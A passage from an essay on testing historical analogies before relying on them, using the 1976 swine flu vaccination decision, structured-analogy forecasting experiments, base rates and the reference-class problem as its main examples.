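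In *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022) taught participants opposite lessons about the Second World War. Some read that harsh treatment of Germany at Versailles in 1919 had helped to cause the war. Others read that the cause was appeasement at Munich. All of them then read an article about the Iran nuclear deal that described the American approach as either uncompromising or conciliatory. If participants applied the lesson, the Versailles group should expect more trouble from the uncompromising approach, and the Munich group should expect more from the conciliatory one.

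The lesson had no clear overall effect on either the first group of 132 participants, mostly Belgian students, or the second group of 392 people in Britain. In both groups, it had more influence on people who knew less about current events. Across four experiments, which also covered the war against Islamic State and the Catalan referendum, the average effect was only 0.08 standard deviations. Among less informed participants it was 0.24, which is still small.

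Whether a tough or a gentle policy looked more dangerous to those participants could depend on which paragraph they had just read. Both paragraphs might be true of Germany, since a country can be treated too harshly in one decade and too leniently in another. But they learned nothing from either paragraph about whether Iran's government resembled Germany's in 1919, in 1938 or at any other time.

Conversely, a parallel that doesn't persuade people may still be sound. The household comparison is weak because a family's spending cuts seldom reduce its own income, whereas a government's cuts can shrink the economy it taxes. This weakness would exist even if British voters hadn't ignored the comparison. How serious it is depends on the state of the economy and how the central bank responds, which opinion polls don't measure.

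## Methods for testing a parallel before relying on it

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Ernest May and Richard Neustadt proposed some short exercises to stop officials from relying on the first parallel that comes to mind. Donato (2024), in *A Framework for Foresight*, describes several of them. The core of the procedure is:

1. List what people know about the present situation, what is unclear and what they only presume.
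2. When someone offers a parallel, list its likenesses to the present situation and its differences from it.
3. Look for other parallels and do the same with them.
4. Ask what new evidence would change each presumption.
5. Have people put odds on what they expect to happen.

May advised a group to keep discussing a parallel until it had found at least three likenesses and three differences.

The fourth step is known as *Alexander's question*, after Russell Alexander, a public health professor who asked a version of it at a meeting about influenza in March 1976. Neustadt knew that case well because he and Fineberg had reconstructed it in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) for a new health secretary who wanted to learn from it.

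### The 1918 parallel in March 1976

In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, an Army camp in New Jersey, began falling ill. Many had that winter's ordinary flu, but a few had a type of virus normally found in pigs. Experts believed that a virus of this type had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about half a million Americans. On 10 March David Sencer, director of the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC), chaired a meeting of an advisory committee there. The table sorts what officials could base a decision on that month, mostly as Neustadt and Fineberg's chapter *The New Flu* describes it.

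| Known | Unclear | Presumed |
|---|---|---|
| One recruit had died, 13 had been ill, and blood tests suggested that up to 500 had caught the virus | Whether the virus would return the next winter | A major change in the virus's surface proteins always leads to a pandemic |
| Searches in New Jersey, at other camps and abroad had found no further spread between people | Whether it had spread only because recruits live so close together | Such changes come about once a decade |
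| People under 50 had no specific antibodies to it | How deadly it was, since no laboratory test could measure that | The vaccine would be safe, and one dose would be enough |

The next step is to compare Fort Dix with 1918. The right-hand column, which isn't part of Neustadt and May's exercise, shows what each item bears on.

| | Fort Dix compared with 1918 | Bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness | The viruses had related surface proteins | Who is immune |
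| Likeness | The virus passed from person to person | Spread |
| Likeness | Young soldiers caught it | Who is at risk |
| Difference | Antibiotics could now treat the bacterial pneumonia that killed many people in 1918 | Number of deaths |
| Difference | Flu of this type had been mild when doctors last saw it in people, in the 1920s | Number of deaths |
| Difference | Manufacturers had time to make a vaccine before the next flu season | What a government could do |

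May's minimum of three likenesses and three differences is easy to reach, and the list alone doesn't favour either side. The right-hand column is more helpful because it shows that the likenesses concern who could catch the virus, while two of the three differences concern how many people it would kill. So 1918 was a reasonable parallel for deciding who might need a vaccine, but a poor one for estimating deaths.

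Officials could also compare the pandemics of 1957 and 1968. Both were far less deadly than 1918, and both times the vaccine reached Americans too late. Those cases were a reason to make vaccine early, but not a reason to expect a catastrophe.

Alexander asked at what point the government would stop preparing to vaccinate everybody and store the vaccine instead. A *New York Times* reporter at the meeting remembered that he asked this seriously and that nobody answered. The committee agreed that manufacturers should make the vaccine and that officials should plan how to give it. Sencer's memo of 13 March then combined making the vaccine and giving it into a single "go or no go" decision. Only the manufacturing was urgent, because the vaccine is grown in fertilised eggs, which the companies had to order within about two weeks.

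One possible answer to Alexander was to store the vaccine and use it only if a second outbreak reached a certain size. Sencer's staff had considered this and decided it was too risky. A shot takes two weeks to give immunity, flu can cross a city in that time, and aeroplanes would carry it across the country. Sencer and Millar (2006) add in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that in 1918 several months passed between an early outbreak at an Army camp in April and the widespread outbreaks of late summer. A quiet spring in 1976 was therefore not very reassuring.

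This is a serious argument for vaccinating early, but the committee still should have said whether any quiet period would count against the parallel with 1918. If a quiet winter in the southern hemisphere would count, officials could have had that evidence by August. CDC followed up reports of swine flu in Manila and Taiwan that July, and all of them were false.

### From long odds to a million deaths

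*Sencer Decides*, the next chapter of Neustadt and Fineberg's book, reports that most people at the 10 March meeting put the chance of a pandemic at between 2 and 20 per cent but didn't tell each other. They also didn't expect a literal repeat of 1918. If a member thought there was a 2 per cent chance of a pandemic, and a 2 per cent chance that any pandemic would be as bad as 1918, the chance of another 1918 would be 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 2,500. With 20 per cent for each, it would be 1 in 25.

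Sencer's memo called a pandemic a "strong possibility". On 15 March David Mathews, the secretary of health, education and welfare, asked for the probability, and an official told him it was unknown. That morning Mathews wrote to the budget director that the 1918 virus was returning and that "this virus will kill one million Americans in 1976". As *Cooper Endorses* points out, he had treated spread and severity as the same thing, turned a possibility into a certainty, and doubled the deaths of 1918 to match a doubled population. Nobody had learned anything new about the virus in the five days all this took.

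The name "swine flu" made these mistakes easier. It covered the virus of 1918, the mild flu of the 1920s, the virus in pigs and the one at Fort Dix. These viruses shared a family of surface proteins, which affect whether people are immune but don't indicate how deadly a virus is. According to Salon's *The last great swine flu epidemic* (2009), President Gerald Ford wrongly told reporters when he signed the funding bill in April that the Fort Dix virus was identical to the deadly one of 1918. If Ford had described the virus instead of relying on its name, he would have had to say that most people under 50 had no immunity to it and that it might be mild or severe, which would still have been a good reason to make a vaccine.

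Sencer and Millar say that CDC deliberately played down 1918 and compared the threat with 1957 and 1968, and that a member of Mathews's staff brought up 1918. This is hard to reconcile with Sencer's own memo, which lists the 1918 death toll as its second fact and first mentions 1968 in its sixth.

Ford did look for dissent. On 24 March he met a group of scientists, asked for a show of hands, and then asked whether anyone objected. Nobody spoke. He offered to hear doubts in private and waited in the Oval Office, but no one came forward. One of the scientists, whom *Ford Announces* quotes without naming, later told Neustadt and Fineberg that he regretted not urging Ford to wait until the threat was real. Alexander was absent because the officials who drew up the list hadn't proposed him.

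### A bad outcome and a bad decision

Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States". Insurers refused to cover the vaccine manufacturers until August, when Congress made the government liable for claims. One company used the wrong virus in two million doses. Trials showed that a single dose didn't protect children.

Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later three elderly people died soon after getting their shots at the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and nine states suspended vaccination, though tests found nothing wrong with the vaccine. According to *Starting and Stopping*, 2.4 million people got the shot that week, 6.4 million in the second week of November and 2.3 million in the second week of December. By then doctors had reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and occasionally fatal paralysis, among vaccinated people.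 Officials suspended the programme on 16 December, after more than 40 million civilians had received the vaccine. The pandemic never came, and the search that autumn found one case of swine flu, in Missouri, that investigators couldn't trace directly to pigs.

The fact that no pandemic occurred doesn't show that the decision was bad. Most of the experts had thought from the start that a pandemic was unlikely and wanted the vaccine as insurance, which can be reasonable to have even if it is never needed.

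The side effect is harder to judge. *Vaccine Hesitancy* reports about one extra case of Guillain-Barré per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 450 cases among 45 million. Sencer's memo put deaths in 1918 at more than 400 per 100,000. If the chance of another 1918 was 1 in 25, a vaccine that protected everyone would have saved an average of 16 lives per 100,000 people, which would easily justify the risk. If the chance was 1 in 2,500, it would have saved an average of 0.16, and the case for vaccinating everyone would have depended on the milder pandemics it might prevent. These figures overstate the vaccine's benefit, since antibiotics would have saved some patients anyway. Even so, the decision depended heavily on the odds of another 1918, which nobody had stated.

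In March 1976, officials committed themselves to mass vaccination months before they had to, without agreeing on what would make them stop. Both criticisms would apply even if the pandemic had come. In their *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that the government could have ordered the vaccine and made its use depend on a trigger that everyone understood, though they admit that hindsight helps. Sencer and Millar still hold that it is better to overreact when lives are at stake. That is a strong argument for buying the vaccine, but a weaker one for injecting 200 million healthy people, because the injection can also do harm.

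### Structured analogies

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a different procedure, which separates the person who supplies the parallels from the person who makes the forecast:

1. An administrator describes the target case and lists its possible outcomes.
2. Experts write down similar cases that they know of.
3. They rate how similar each case is to the target.
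4. They match the outcome of each case to one of the possible outcomes of the target.
5. The administrator derives a forecast from these answers.

Suppose an expert is asked about a nurses' strike and thinks of three others. A strike by ferry workers, which she rates 8 out of 10 for similarity, ended in a compromise. Strikes by teachers and firefighters, which she rates 5 each, ended with the employer winning. An administrator who relies on the most similar case will forecast a compromise, but one who adds up the ratings for each outcome will forecast a win for the employer, by 10 to 8. The administrator therefore has to choose the rule before seeing the ratings, because anyone who chooses it afterward can pick the rule that gives the forecast they want.

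The method makes it harder for experts to fit a parallel to the conclusion they want, and it makes them look for more than one parallel. But they still choose the cases, so an official who wants a war can list the 1938 Munich agreement and rate it 10 for similarity.

The test used eight real conflicts, including a nurses' strike, a hostile takeover and nations preparing for war. They were disguised or obscure enough that people were unlikely to recognise them. Experts and students had already tried to predict the same eight decisions from a short list of options, without any special method, in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004). The table also includes results from related work by Green in which students acted out the conflicts.

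| Who made the forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|
| Someone guessing at random | 28% |
| Students without a method | 29% |
| Experts without a method | 32% |
| Experts using structured analogies | 46% |
| Those of them who thought of two or more cases and had direct experience of the closest | 60% |
| Students playing the parts of the people involved | 62% |

Experts without a method did little better than chance, and those with five or more years of experience did slightly worse than those with less. This is a reason to be wary of relying on an experienced person's feeling that they have seen a situation before.

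The gain from 32 to 46 per cent is encouraging but uncertain. An earlier analysis of the method gave a similar score, 45 per cent, but used only 60 forecasts by experts working alone. With so few forecasts, chance could easily move the score by 13 points in either direction, and eight conflicts are a small sample of disputes.

The 60 per cent figure needs more caution, because experts who can think of two similar cases and have lived through one may know more about that kind of conflict, or may have had easier conflicts to predict. Some conflicts were much easier than others. Without any method, experts were right about the nurses' strike 73 per cent of the time, but none of eight got the takeover right. To find out how much the method contributed, researchers would have to compare equally experienced people forecasting the same conflict with and without it.

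Role-play did better than analogies even though the players were students. This may be because acting out a quarrel shows how each side reacts to the other, which is hard to work out in one's head. Role-play suits questions such as how a union will respond to an offer, but it wouldn't have helped Ford predict whether a virus would spread.

In 2015, Konstantinos Nikolopoulos and colleagues found a smaller benefit from structured analogies in forecasting the impact of unusual events. The method improved accuracy by 8.4 per cent over unaided judgement, while groups of experts who discussed the question improved it by 54.4 per cent. Green and Armstrong had found that collaboration didn't help, so the value of discussion may depend on the task.

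### Base rates and the choice of a class

Another way to avoid relying on one striking case is to check the *base rate*, which is how often something happens in a whole class of similar cases. After the deaths in Pittsburgh, a CDC official estimated that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans aged 70 to 74 die on any given day. If a programme vaccinates 100,000 people of that age, about 10 to 12 of them will die within a day of the shot even if the vaccine is harmless. The official would have done better to publish the figure before vaccination began.

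Base rates have to come from real cases, because imagining cases gives no information about how real ones end. Green and Armstrong asked some students to imagine 100 situations like the one described and say how many would end in each way. Others picked the most likely outcome. Both groups were right 33 per cent of the time.

The best evidence that training helps comes from a forecasting tournament that the research arm of the US intelligence agencies ran from 2011 to 2015. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who led the winning team, gave a randomly chosen group of volunteers less than an hour's training, which included how to start from a comparison class. The trained group did 6 to 11 per cent better than an untrained one on the *Brier score*, which is based on the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecast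 that gave it a probability of 0.7 scores 0.09, and one that gave it 0.6 scores 0.16.

That gain is modest but took little effort, and it is fairly trustworthy because people were randomly assigned to the training. The training also covered other skills, such as averaging several estimates, so the gain can't be attributed to base rates alone. The questions had clear answers, usually within months, whereas a government trying to judge whether an intervention will look wise in ten years has a harder question and no score to learn from.

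Choosing the class is also difficult, because any event belongs to many classes, and these can have very different base rates. Philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*. Here are three classes for the outbreak at Fort Dix, using only cases officials could have known about in March 1976.

| Class | Earlier cases | Pandemics that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Major changes in the surface proteins of human flu | 1957 and 1968 | 2 of 2 |
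| People infected with swine flu after contact with pigs | Documented American cases in 1974 and 1975 | 0 of 2 |
| Swine flu that spreads between people in one camp and apparently nowhere else | None known | No figure |

The table doesn't show which class to use. Fort Dix differed from the pig cases because the virus had passed between hundreds of people who had no contact with pigs, and from 1957 and 1968 because it seemed not to have spread beyond the camp. The narrowest class fits best but contains no past cases. To choose a class, an expert would need some idea of what makes a new flu virus spread, and so would be judging similarity again.

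The way a class is described can also assume the conclusion. In one illustration, Green and Armstrong suggest replacing the question of whether the United States will sign the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, with the question of how often it would sign a treaty that brought "certain harm to the nation's interests in return for uncertain benefits". Supporters of the treaty would be unlikely to accept that it belongs in that class. They might ask instead how often countries sign treaties that protect them from a shared danger, and expect a higher number.

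A forecaster can at least compare the base rates from several reference classes. If the rates are similar, the choice of class hardly matters, but when they range from 0 to 100 percent, as they do for Fort Dix, there is little reason to trust any one of them.

### Lists without an explanation

Neustadt and May's procedure rests on case histories rather than experimental evidence like this. Donato's main success story is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's advisers compared an American air strike on Cuba with Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, which helped to persuade him against it, and they dropped less useful parallels with Suez and the Berlin blockade. But they did this 24 years before *Thinking in Time* appeared, so the crisis is stronger evidence that examining parallels carefully helps than that giving officials a set of lists will make them careful.

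Neustadt and May also knew how their cases had ended when they looked for the mistakes. Researchers could test the exercises more fairly by disguising old decisions, as Green and Armstrong did, and giving the exercises to a random half of the teams. Brands and Suri note in *Thinking about History and Foreign Policy* that books by May and Neustadt still dominate the subject decades later, so such a test seems overdue.

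Brands and Suri also warn that the differences between two periods almost always matter more than the similarities. Applied as a rule, this would count against even the sound part of the parallel with 1918. Antibiotics became available only after 1918, but that difference had no bearing on whether a 30-year-old could catch the virus.

In 2009, as the Obama administration debated sending more troops to Afghanistan, White House sceptics were reading a book about how gradual escalation had failed in Vietnam. The favourite at the Pentagon was a book arguing that the Army had found a strategy that worked in Vietnam, but lost because support at home collapsed. Both groups could have agreed on every similarity and difference between the two wars. They disagreed about why America lost in Vietnam, which is the first question in Bartha's procedure, and so they disagreed about which differences were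 critical.

Alexander's question could have helped both sides if they had answered it before the troops went. Officials who blamed public impatience for the defeat in Vietnam could have said how much they expected the Afghan army to improve if the public allowed two more years. The sceptics could have said how many districts the Afghan government would have to hold without American troops to change their minds.
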